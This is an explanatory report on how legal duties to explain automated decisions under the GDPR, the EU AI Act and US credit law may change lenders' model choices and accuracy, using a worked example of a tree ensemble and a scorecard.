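# Legal rights to explanation and their effect on the accuracy of automated decisions

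## How a duty to explain can change a decision

An explanation duty is a legal obligation to tell someone how or why a decision was made. Laws in Europe and the United States place such duties on lenders, employers and public authorities, and related rules affect the software that clinicians use. The duty can change the decision itself as well as require an explanation afterwards. A lender that has to state its reasons may choose a model whose decisions it can explain, and that model would refuse different people from the one the lender would otherwise have used.

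### Who owes an explanation to whom

Under US credit law, a lender that refuses credit, or otherwise treats an applicant less favourably, must send the applicant an adverse-action notice. The notice must state the principal reasons, meaning the few factors on which the lender actually based its decision. *Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on this rule, adds that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant. A separate statute on consumer reports also requires notices for insurance and employment decisions, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Adverse Action Notice Requirements Under the ECOA and the FCRA*.

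The European Union's AI Act divides the duty to explain between the provider, the company that supplies a system, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) describes three layers of duty for "high-risk" systems, a class that includes credit scoring. The provider must prepare technical documentation of the system's design, logic and performance, and must also write instructions for the deployer. The deployer then owes an explanation to the person affected by the decision. A bank that buys scoring software, for example, receives instructions from the vendor and owes an explanation to the people it turns down. Deployers can be public authorities as well as private firms, according to the definition reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. The provider's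 duties for systems of this kind take effect on 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

### Three things called an explanation

"Explanation" can mean a general account of how a system works, the reasons behind one decision, or information that lets a professional check a recommendation. A lender could supply any one of these without the others.

A general explanation of an automated system describes what Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi call "system functionality" in *Why a right to explanation of automated decision-making does not exist*. Their example is credit scoring. Before anyone applies, the company can describe the types of data it considers, the categories in its decision tree, the purpose of the score and the score's effect on, say, an interest rate. Every applicant gets the same text, and the company can write it without changing the model.

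The reasons for an individual decision are which data counted in that person's case and how much weight they had. These reasons generally exist only after the decision has been made. Wachter and colleagues allow one exception, when a company uses a simple linear model and discloses it fully. An applicant can then, in principle, calculate the result herself and work out the reasons in advance. The AI Act's right to "clear and meaningful explanations" covers both the system's role in a particular decision and the main elements of that decision (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*).

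*Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017), written by a working group of lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists, argues that an explanation should let an observer judge how much a particular input influenced the output. It should therefore answer at least one of these questions: what the main factors were, whether changing a certain factor would have changed the outcome, or why two similar cases had different outcomes. An investigator can do this without examining the model's internals, by changing one input, running the system again and checking whether the output changes.

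Information for checking a recommendation goes to someone who has not yet decided. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) describes four criteria that software must meet to avoid regulation as a medical device. The fourth is that the software should enable clinicians to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the recommendation. This is weaker than a flat duty to explain because it is only a condition for an exemption, and the patient need never see the explanation. But its purpose is to influence a decision that is still open. A letter explaining a refusal comes too late to influence the decision, unless the applicant contests it or applies again.

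### A lender with 10,000 applicants

Suppose a lender receives 10,000 loan applications, and 1,000 of the applicants would default if they got the money. The lender can choose between two systems. (The figures here are invented, to keep the arithmetic easy.)

System A is a tree ensemble, which combines the results of hundreds or thousands of decision trees. Each tree sorts applicants through a series of yes-or-no questions. System B is a scorecard, in which each answer on the application carries a fixed number of points and the lender adds them up. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) describes how an analyst sets the points in a conventional scorecard, by measuring how common a category, such as a recent missed payment, is among defaulters relative to other borrowers and multiplying that value by a regression coefficient. Heavy credit card use then carries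 the same points for every applicant, whereas in a tree ensemble its effect can vary with the applicant's payment history and the age of her credit file.

System B is a readable model, meaning that a person can follow its whole calculation. *It's Just Not That Simple*, by Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, reports that practitioners generally put rule lists, decision trees and linear models in this class, but adds that size matters as well as type. A person can trace one shallow tree but not a thousand of them, so System A is not readable even though each of its parts is.

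Both systems refuse 1,500 people. The last column gives a lender that refuses nobody.

| | System A | System B | Approve everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants refused | 1,500 | 1,500 | 0 |
| Future defaulters refused | 700 | 650 | 0 |
| Good payers refused (errors) | 800 | 850 | 0 |
| Future defaulters approved (errors) | 300 | 350 | 1,000 |
| All errors | 1,100 | 1,200 | 1,000 |
| Accuracy | 89% | 88% | 90% |

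Accuracy is the share of cases a system gets right. Its weakness, as the last column shows, is that a lender can score 90% by approving every applicant when defaults are rare. No lender would want that policy, since a default usually costs far more than the profit on one good loan. Both systems are clearly useful, because refusing 1,500 applicants at random would catch only about 150 defaulters.

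For this reason, researchers often report AUC instead. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case, here a future defaulter, above a random negative one. Random ranking gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUC measures how well the model orders people by risk, whatever cut-off the lender chooses. It is the better measure of a scoring model, although the decision an applicant receives depends on which side of the cut-off their score falls.

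### Lost accuracy and changed decisions

If the explanation duty leads the lender to replace A with B, accuracy falls by one percentage point, which means 100 more errors. The number of people affected by the duty may be much larger than 100.

A decision counts as changed when the system with the explanation duty reaches a different outcome from the system without it. Suppose A and B disagree about 600 applicants. Since each refuses 1,500 in total, A alone refuses 300 of the 600 and B alone refuses the other 300. Suppose also that 100 of the people only A refuses would default, as would 50 of those only B refuses. Then A is right about 350 of the 600 (100 defaulters it stops and 250 good payers it lets through), and B is right about the other 250. The difference is the 100 errors in the table. Under B, 250 good payers lose a loan they would have had under A, while 200 others gain one.

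The accuracy figures alone do not fix the number at 600. When there are only two possible outcomes, two systems can disagree about a person only if exactly one of them is wrong. The disagreements therefore cannot exceed the two sets of errors added together, 1,100 + 1,200 = 2,300, and they cannot be fewer than the difference, 100. A one-point gap in accuracy is compatible with anything in between. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, state the upper limit in general form:

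changed decisions ≤ 2 × (error rate of the original system) + (gap in error rates)

For the lender, this gives 2 × 11% + 1% = 23%. Nearly all of that comes from the errors System A was already making. If A had been wrong about only 2% of applicants, the same one-point gap would mean that at most 5% of decisions could change. A duty that forces a change of model can therefore change the most decisions where prediction is hard.

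Marx and colleagues measured how much similarly accurate models can disagree on real data, using the ProPublica COMPAS records of US criminal defendants, which are used to predict who will reoffend. They found a model that was only 1% less accurate than the best one but gave conflicting predictions for over 17% of people. For 44% of people, at least one such near-equal model gave a different prediction from the best one. These are worst cases because the method searches for the near-equal models that disagree most, while a lender who switches to a scorecard for the sake of its notices is not looking for disagreement. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) concludes that conflict between similarly accurate models may be far less severe than worst-case analysis suggests, because it depends on how far their predictions overlap. The 6% in the lender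 example is well within the range these results allow, but a real lender would have to compare the two systems on the same applicants to find its own figure.

If model A refuses an applicant whom model B would accept, a notice that accurately lists A's reasons still doesn't settle why the lender used A. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) calls this a "crisis of justifiability", a phrase from Black, Raghavan and Solon, because the refused person has grounds to question the decision when an equally accurate model would have approved the loan.

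### Four routes from duty to decision

A lender might also respond in ways other than replacing the model, and describing them requires three more terms. An after-the-fact explanation is an account that a separate method produces once a model has decided. A rationale is a set of reasons, in ordinary language, from the system that makes the decision. Either one is faithful if it describes what actually produced the decision. According to Sovrano and colleagues, a faithful explanation names every factor that influenced the output and no others, and if the model discriminates, a faithful explanation shows this.

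The routes are these:

1. Limiting the model: the lender gives up System A for System B, whose reasons it can read straight off the scorecard, and every disagreement between the two becomes a changed decision.
2. Explaining afterwards: the lender keeps System A and adds an after-the-fact explanation, which leaves each decision as it was but may give the applicant reasons that are not the real ones.
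3. Writing reasons first: a language model writes a rationale before it answers, and because it then produces the answer from a text that includes the rationale, the answer can come out differently.
4. Changing what readers do: a loan officer overrides the score, a clinician accepts a recommendation, or a refused applicant pays down a card and applies again, each because of what the explanation said.

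Doshi-Velez and colleagues cite research in which having to explain a decision had both good and bad effects on people's choices. They also point to juries, which US law does not require to give reasons, partly for fear that public accountability would push jurors towards popular but legally wrong verdicts. Software, they argued, feels no social pressure and so does not need this protection. Their argument, made in 2017, fits a tree ensemble well, but is less suited to a system that composes its reasons while working towards its answer. They were more worried that the people in charge might reject a system's best decision for a worse one with a more appealing or legally defensible explanation. In that case the duty to explain would lower accuracy without changing the model.

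### Two views of the cost

Bell and colleagues describe two opposed positions in the field. One is that accuracy and explainability conflict, so requiring a readable model leads to more errors. The other is that this loss of accuracy rarely appears in practice, and readable models should be the default. *Improving Explanations* (2026) calls the existence of the trade-off "contentious".

Readable models are a subset of all models, so the best readable model can never beat the best model overall on the same data and measure. It can match the best model, however, and part of the disagreement is about how often it does, or comes close enough that the difference doesn't matter. Those who expect readable models to be less accurate can point to results like the one in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), where an unreadable model reached an AUC of 0.917 and a readable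 one 0.900. Those who call this loss of accuracy a myth can point to *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026), which found a readable model for heart-risk screening statistically equivalent to nearly every alternative.

Some authors reject the terms of the argument. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) disputes the idea of an "interpretability tax" and argues that training a model to explain itself faithfully can improve its accuracy. *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2026), which draws on interviews in finance, concludes that accuracy and legal compliance are both fixed constraints there, and that whether anyone can use and defend a system depends on how easy it is to understand. Both of the original sides assume that people understand a scorecard or a small tree better than an ensemble, an assumption Bell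 and colleagues later tested with users.

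## What European and British law requires

Europe's main duty to explain automated decisions comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, which has applied since 2018. It binds any "controller", meaning an organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. The AI Act adds a second duty for some of the same decisions. The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since rewritten the part on automated decisions. These laws do not specify which models a lender may use, so their effect on that choice depends on how courts and regulators interpret a few general phrases.

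### How the GDPR applies to a refused loan

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), set out three conditions for it in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment: there must be a decision, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must have legal effects for the person or affect them in a similarly significant way. The regulation gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as one example.

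If the lender lets System A, the tree ensemble, refuse 1,500 people without anyone looking at their files, Article 22 covers those refusals. It generally doesn't apply if a loan officer makes each decision after weighing the score against other evidence. Guidelines from the European data protection authorities require real involvement by someone with the authority and competence to change the outcome, so Article 22 still applies if the officer routinely signs off the score.

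Although Article 22 is worded as a right, the Court treats it as a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not the applicant objects. The prohibition does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the applicant, if a law authorises it, or if she has explicitly consented. A lender relying on the contract or on consent must at least let her get a human to intervene, give her point of view and contest the decision. The Court held that a law authorising automated decisions must provide the same protections.

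Articles 13, 14 and 15 also entitle the applicant to "meaningful information about the logic involved", as well as the significance and expected consequences of the processing. Article 13 requires the lender to provide this information when it collects data from her, and Article 14 covers data obtained elsewhere, for example from a credit agency. Article 15 lets her request the information, including after the lender rejects her application.

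Recital 71 lists, among the protections a person should have, the right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment". Article 22 contains the other protections on the list but omits this one. A recital is a paragraph in the preamble of an EU law, which courts use to interpret the articles but which creates no obligation by itself.

An applicant who gets no satisfactory answer can complain to the national data protection authority. If the authority rejects her complaint, she can challenge that decision in court. She can also sue the lender directly and claim compensation for damage. Both cases that settled the meaning of these articles began with a complaint to an authority.

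### The dispute over a right to explanation

In 2017 Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued that the GDPR contained no right to have an individual decision explained. The right appeared only in a non-binding recital, and legislators had considered adding it to the binding text but did not. The notices required by Articles 13 and 14 usually come before any decision, so they can only describe how the system works in general. Article 15 uses the same words, and Wachter and colleagues concluded that it required the same general description. They recommended adding the missing right.

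Selbst and Powles replied later that year in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*. They argued that whether information is meaningful depends on who receives it and what she needs it for. It must at least let her use her other rights, including the right to contest the decision. They also rejected the sharp distinction between explaining a system and explaining a decision. A fixed model always gives the same output for the same input, so someone who knows enough about the model and her own data can work out why it refused her.

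If Wachter and colleagues are right, a lender could give a refused applicant a general description of how its system works, and could use any model. Selbst and Powles read the law as requiring reasons for each refusal, and those reasons are easier to obtain from some models than from others.

### Who has to explain a bought score

In the SCHUFA case, a lender refused a loan to a German woman, OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a credit information agency. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held about her and to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA gave her her score and outlined its methods, but it cited trade secrecy and would not reveal which elements went into the score or how much each one counted. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

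If the Court had accepted this last argument, OQ might have been unable to get an explanation from anyone. SCHUFA would not have owed her one because it would have made no decision, and the lender could not have explained a score it had only received. The Court therefore held that calculating a score is itself a decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court, a poor score led banks to refuse a consumer's loan in almost all cases.

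If System A belongs to an outside agency and its score determines the outcome of nearly every application, the agency must give applicants the information about the system's logic. The lender can't remove that duty by having an officer approve outcomes the score has already determined.

The judgment extended the duty to explain to more companies and also dealt with errors. Relying on recital 71, the Court held that a national law authorising automated decisions must oblige controllers to use appropriate mathematical or statistical procedures and to take measures that minimise the risk of errors.

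### What Dun & Bradstreet had to explain

The dispute in the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) began when a mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy enough. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to disclose meaningful information about the logic involved. The agency challenged the order in court, claiming a trade secret, and lost in October 2019.

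CK still received no new information. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided it was enough that the agency had told her it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". She challenged that decision too, and the Vienna court asked the CJEU what the agency had to disclose.

An expert appointed by the Vienna court had proposed that CK receive, at minimum, the data used for each factor, the mathematical formula, the value she was given on each factor, and the ranges within which different data earn the same value. The agency should also give her a list of scores produced under the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check its answer.

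The Vienna court had reason to want explanations checked. The information CK received indicated that her credit standing was very good, yet the phone company had refused her because of the assessment it was sent. If both are true, the explanation she received did not accurately reflect how she was assessed.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the CJEU held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation", covering both how the mechanism works and the result it reached. The Court followed the Opinion of its Advocate General, Richard de la Tour (2024), an independent adviser to the judges. It reasoned, much as Selbst and Powles had, that the main purpose of the information is to let people contest a decision, which they can't do properly without understanding the reasons for it. Recital 71 is still not binding in itself, but the Court used it to interpret a binding article. For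 decisions covered by Article 22, the ruling largely settles the dispute against Wachter and colleagues.

The controller must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. The word "actually" rules out both a general leaflet about credit scoring and a plausible story unconnected with the real calculation. The agency therefore had to explain how it reached the result that led to CK being refused. If that result differed from the one it had given her, it also had to explain the difference.

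The Court did not adopt the expert's list. It held that neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. So even a lender with a readable model, such as a long scorecard, would have to do more than send a refused applicant the whole points table. A lender using System A could not avoid giving an explanation by arguing that a thousand trees are too complicated to explain, because the Court held that complexity does not remove the duty.

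The Court suggested that the Vienna court could consider an explanation clear enough if it showed CK how far different personal data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, which describes how a person's data would have had to differ for the outcome to change.

Suppose the lender's System B approves applicants with at least 600 points, and a woman with 585 has lost 25 for a recent missed payment. Without the missed payment, she would have had 610 points and got the loan. The lender can work this out by hand. With System A, it would have to remove the missed payment from her data and run the model again, but it could give her a similar explanation. The lender would not have to disclose a formula in either case.

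The judgment leaves the Vienna court to decide whether the controller must explain the effect of different data. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), says only that such information "could" be appropriate. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary on a consumer law blog, goes further and includes it in what the controller must explain. Under the judgment, a lender could presumably comply in another way. It is also unclear whether one statement about the effect of different data would always be enough. The applicant with 585 points learns that the missed payment mattered, but little about how her income or the age of her accounts affected the score.

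The Court held that a controller that considers the information a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the applicant may see. It also held that the GDPR precludes a rule like Austria's, which generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* points out that consumers still have no automatic right to see how an agency weights their data. A lender can therefore keep the details of a complex model from its competitors, as long as it will show them to the authority or court.

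### The AI Act's separate right

Article 86 of the AI Act is broader than Article 22 of the GDPR in one respect, because it also covers decisions that are not fully automated. According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the deployer need only decide "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system. The system must be listed in Annex III, which covers uses such as recruitment, education and credit scoring, but systems for critical infrastructure are excluded. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected must consider that these effects harm her health, safety or fundamental rights.

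A job applicant rejected by a manager who relied on a ranking tool could therefore ask for an explanation under Article 86, even though she might have no claim under Article 22. The explanation may be less detailed, however. An employer could arguably cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision by describing how the manager used the ranking and which considerations were decisive, without explaining how the tool calculated the ranking.

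Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. Since *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the GDPR has provided it for fully automated decisions. The EU's 2023 directive on consumer credit, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, also lets a consumer ask for a clear explanation whenever the assessment of her creditworthiness involves automated processing, even if a loan officer makes the final decision. Article 86 may therefore add little for the lender with 10,000 applicants. It probably matters more to job applicants, students and people claiming public benefits.

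Enforcement is less developed than under the GDPR. A person can complain to the authority that supervises AI systems, but Article 86 itself contains no remedy for a refusal to explain. A German-language legal opinion published by Austria's social affairs ministry considers how an affected person could enforce the right and whether they could claim damages under other laws, including the GDPR.

Article 13 also requires the provider to design a high-risk system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. This transparency is for the bank's staff, who can be trained and given analytical tools, so a system may satisfy Article 13 even if no applicant could follow its calculation. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy throughout the system's life, and the provider must state that level and how it measured it in the instructions for use.

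### When Article 86 takes effect

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. A few days before that date, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which include Articles 13 and 15. These sections will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The legislators cited delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

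The regulation did not change Article 86, which is in a different chapter from the sections the legislators chose to postpone. A bank also does not need a technical standard to tell an applicant why it refused her. The general starting date of 2 August 2026, which FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* also lists, therefore seems to apply, and if so, people already have the right.

The opposing argument is that Article 86 depends on the term "high-risk AI system", and Article 6, which classifies systems as high-risk, does not apply to Annex III systems until December 2027. Until then, arguably, no system is legally high-risk and nobody can use the right to an explanation.

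Under a transitional rule, the Act will apply to operators (including deployers) of high-risk systems already in use before the postponed date only if the design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, the rule could exempt a lender that began using System A in 2026 from Article 86 until the system was significantly redesigned. However, the recital explaining the rule is about whether providers need new certification, which suggests that the rule was not meant to take a right away from applicants. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

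If the literal reading is correct, the rule could discourage a switch to models that are easier to explain, which explanation duties might be expected to encourage. A lender would stay exempt if it kept its old ensemble, but would take on all the obligations for high-risk systems if it replaced the ensemble with a new scorecard in 2028.

Official guidance has not resolved the question. FPF notes that the European Commission published draft guidelines on classifying high-risk systems in May 2026 and has until August 2027 to issue the final version. The Commission must also publish guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15, 25 and 26, but Article 86 is not on that list. A cautious deployer would answer requests for explanation now, especially since the GDPR or consumer credit law will often require an answer anyway.

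### Enforcement and proposed changes

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for breaching the GDPR's prohibition, the largest penalty so far for automated decisions. According to the authority's statement, quoted in Security Affairs' *When the Algorithm Fires You*, the company's systems temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts when they detected possible fraud or when customer reviews were too low. Drivers whose reviews stayed low lost their accounts permanently. The authority also found that Uber had not sufficiently informed drivers. *Dutch Data Protection Authority Fines Uber €825 Million* (Ravia and Hammer, 2026) reports that the conduct took place between 2018 and 2022 and has since stopped. Uber told Reuters that it would appeal and that its policies include human review (Sterling, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating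 driver suspensions*).

A more readable system would not obviously have helped Uber. "Your customer ratings stayed too low" is easy to understand, and a company could apply such a rule without machine learning. The central breach was that software made the decisions alone. By comparison, the same authority had fined Uber €10 million in December 2023 for failing to inform drivers, according to *Automated decisions*, a statement by the French regulator CNIL. The two fines concern different conduct, so the amounts aren't directly comparable, but a company looking at both would probably worry more about the lack of human involvement in its decisions than about the quality of its explanations.

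The European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 in November 2025. The proposal would have turned the article into a list of circumstances in which automated decisions are allowed, and clarified that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. That would have helped lenders, which currently risk the objection that a loan officer could make the decision. Drafts in the Council, where national governments negotiate, dropped the change. The proposal is part of a wider package on digital rules. Article 22 remains unchanged pending agreement on the rest of the package, which the consultancy usd's *Digital Omnibus on AI* forecasts for the first half of 2027.

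### British law after the 2025 Act

The United Kingdom has gone further than the Commission proposed. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which have been in force since February 2026. The new articles remove the general prohibition but keep strict limits on significant decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin. A British lender using ordinary financial data can automate its refusals without obtaining explicit consent or showing that automation is necessary for a contract, although it still needs a lawful basis for using the data.

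The lender must still give applicants information about significant decisions made solely by automated means, and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The Act treats a decision as solely automated when there is no "meaningful human involvement", and ministers can define that phrase further by regulation.

British applicants also keep the right of access in Article 15, including its provision on meaningful information. But British courts may consider *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* and need not follow it, because CJEU judgments made after the end of 2020 do not bind them. British applicants can therefore argue for the same explanation as applicants in the EU, but they are less certain to get it.

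### Whether the law requires a less accurate model

None of these laws expressly requires the lender to replace System A with System B, which makes 100 more errors. The GDPR regulates what the lender tells people and how they can respond. The CJEU did not ask Dun & Bradstreet to simplify its scoring. It suggested explaining how different data would have changed the result, which the lender could do with either system.

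The law could still indirectly require System B. The lender must explain the procedure it actually applied, however complex it is. If it could not explain System A's decisions faithfully and understandably, it could not meet this duty while letting System A decide alone. It would then have to change the model or meaningfully involve a person in the decisions. Whether System B would be legally necessary therefore depends on how well current methods can explain an ensemble's decisions after they are made.

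The law can also discourage lenders from switching to a less accurate model. After SCHUFA, a lender relying on a national law that permits automated decisions should expect that law to require measures against errors. If System A's decisions can be explained adequately, the lender could find it hard to defend replacing the system with a scorecard that makes more mistakes. But the Court did not require lenders to use the most accurate model available. It referred to "appropriate" procedures and set no minimum level of accuracy.

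The AI Act gives the provider similar discretion. Article 13 requires sufficient transparency and Article 15 an appropriate level of accuracy, and neither takes priority over the other. A system with 88% accuracy could satisfy both articles, and so could one with 89%. If a provider could make a system sufficiently transparent only by letting its accuracy fall below an appropriate level, the system would fail one requirement or the other, and the provider could not lawfully sell it for that use.

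A lender may replace System A with a scorecard even if the law doesn't require it. A scorecard makes it easier to answer an access request and to defend the answer before an authority. The savings may matter more to the lender than 100 errors in 10,000, especially as applicants bear part of the loss from each wrong refusal. Another lender might keep System A and pay loan officers to review its refusals. This could take the decisions outside Article 22 if the officers really decide, but their judgement would then also affect accuracy.

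## What US credit law requires and how the reasons are calculated

Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, US federal law does not generally prohibit automated credit decisions. A lender may let software refuse every application, but it must give reasons for each refusal, whether software or a loan officer decided. This duty comes from two statutes. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) forbids discrimination in lending and has required reasons since Congress amended it in 1976. The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) governs the files and scores that credit bureaus sell. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes the detailed rules under ECOA, known as Regulation B, and publishes official comments on them.

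### What the notice must contain

A lender takes adverse action when it refuses credit on substantially the terms requested, closes an account, worsens the account's terms or declines to raise a credit limit. Under the CFPB's official comments, the lender must notify an applicant within 30 days of receiving the information it normally considers. It can give the reasons in that notice or tell the applicant that she has a right to ask for them.

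The reasons must be specific, so a lender can't just say that the applicant missed a qualifying score or fell short of its internal standards. It must name factors that it actually scored and include every principal reason, even one with no obvious connection to repayment, such as the age of a car. Regulation B doesn't set a number of reasons. The advice that more than four are unlikely to help doesn't override the ban on omissions, so a lender with five principal reasons should presumably name all five.

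The US duty is in one respect lighter than the European one in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it is enough to state "length of residence" as a reason.

Involving a loan officer can take a decision outside Article 22, but US law still requires the lender to give reasons for a refusal. If an applicant passes System A and an officer then refuses her, the reasons must come from what the officer reviewed. If System A puts her in a grey band between passing and failing, and the officer refuses her after a further review, the reasons must come from both stages.

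The FCRA applies to anyone who relies even partly on a consumer report to act against a person, including employers, landlords and insurers as well as lenders, as the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) points out. If they used a credit score, they must disclose it along with the key factors that lowered it, in order of importance. The statute generally limits the list to four factors but allows a fifth when the number of recent credit inquiries is a key factor.

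Those key factors explain the bureau's score, but ECOA requires the lender to give the reasons for its decision. If a lender refuses someone because of overdue debts in her credit report, it must tell her so, even if it has already sent her the bureau's list of key factors. American law thus avoids some of the difficulty over scores bought from a bureau that arose in the SCHUFA case.

Congress required the notices for two main reasons. It expected lenders who had to explain themselves to discriminate less, and it wanted applicants to learn how to improve their credit or correct mistakes in their files.

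### Models whose reasons a lender cannot state

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) concluded that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if doing so prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons. A lender's failure to understand its own model is no defence. In a footnote, the agency added that after-the-fact explanations only approximate a model, and that the lender must be able to check how accurate the approximation is. It warned that this may not be possible for less interpretable models.

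On this reading, US law comes closer than European law to dictating which model a lender uses. If the lender could not verify its explanations of System A's refusals, it would have to stop using System A to refuse people.

The CFPB publishes a sample notice with a checklist of common reasons. In its 2023 circular, the CFPB said that a lender breaks the law if it ticks the nearest item when its model relied on something else. If a model refuses an applicant because of her profession, for example, "income insufficient for amount of credit requested" would probably not be an acceptable reason, even if the lender believes that the profession predicts income. A lender that cuts a customer's credit limit because of where he shops would likely have to name the type of shop, since "purchasing history" is too vague.

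On 12 May 2025 the CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents, including the 2022 and 2023 circulars. Neither circular had bound lenders directly, because the agency issued them as statements of policy. The withdrawal did not change ECOA, the FCRA, Regulation B or the official comments, which do bind lenders.

The rule against unexplainable models was an inference from those texts. They require accurate reasons for every refusal and make no exception for complicated models, so a lender that can't work out its model's reasons breaks the law whenever it refuses someone. A court could reach the same conclusion without the circular. Applicants can sue under ECOA, and state attorneys general can enforce federal consumer finance law. The withdrawal probably made federal enforcement less likely, but a lender would be unwise to treat it as permission to use unexplainable models.

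### The 2026 rule and state law

In April 2026 the CFPB amended Regulation B to remove the "effects test" for discrimination, narrow the ban on discouraging people from applying, and restrict credit programmes for disadvantaged groups (CFPB, *12 CFR Part 1002*). It did not change the section on adverse-action notices, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026), an analysis by the NCLC, a consumer law centre that opposes the changes.

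The effects test still matters to the choice of model. Under it, a practice that looked neutral but disadvantaged a protected group more than others could be unlawful unless it met a legitimate business need that less harmful means could not meet as well. A lender with two similarly accurate systems therefore had a reason to compare whom each refused. The CFPB now reads ECOA as covering neutral criteria only when a lender intends them as stand-ins for a characteristic such as race. An accurate notice could help an applicant spot a suspicious criterion, although one letter can't show how the lender treated everyone else.

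The rule took effect on 21 July 2026, but two lawsuits make its future uncertain. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that a fair housing group is challenging the rule in Washington and that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association filed a second suit in October. Lenders can also still face claims under state law. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), courts and state agencies read fair lending statutes in New York and Illinois as allowing claims about unequal effects.

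States are also adding explanation duties that extend beyond credit. Colorado's SB 26-189, enacted in 2026, replaced the state's 2024 AI law with narrower duties, mainly to tell people about automated decisions and explain those that go against them. California's privacy regulator has adopted rules that, from January 2027, let people ask a business about the logic behind a significant automated decision and how it led to their outcome. Lending counts as a significant decision under these rules, but the state's privacy statute exempts much of the data that federal financial privacy law and the FCRA already cover, so a consumer lender's notices will still depend mainly on federal law.

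### Counting the points lost on a scorecard

The official comments describe two acceptable ways for a lender that uses a scoring system to find the principal reasons for a refusal. The lender can identify the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of applicants who only just passed, or furthest below the average of all applicants. It may also use any other method that gives substantially similar results.

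The woman who scored 585 on System B fell short of the 600 needed for a loan. The table divides her points among four factors and gives invented averages for the two comparison groups.

| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment record | 120 | 140 | 20 | 150 | 30 |
| Use of credit limit | 150 | 155 | 5 | 185 | 35 |
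| Length of history | 140 | 150 | 10 | 165 | 25 |
| Income | 175 | 160 | −15 | 160 | −15 |
| Total | 585 | 605 | 20 | 660 | 75 |

The applicant's payment record is the leading reason if the lender compares her with people who just passed, but her heavy use of credit is the leading reason if it compares her with all applicants. Both calculations describe the scorecard correctly and follow the official comments, so the lender has some choice over what it tells her even when the model is fully readable.

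Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, trace this freedom to the law, which never properly defines a principal reason. They point out that both official methods identify the applicant's worst deficiencies without measuring the distance to the cut-off, and these may not be the near misses that a counterfactual explanation would pick out. They see a case for each approach, because a person deserves to know what counted against her and can also use practical advice.

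They also doubt that a factor translates neatly into something a person can do. An applicant whose notice mentions low income might take a better-paid job, only to lose points for having just started it. (They add that it is unclear whether lenders actually use either of the official methods.)

### Dividing the gap in a complex model

System A has no table of points because the effect of one factor can depend on the others. The lender can still change one factor at a time and see what happens to the score, but the result depends on which factor it changes first.

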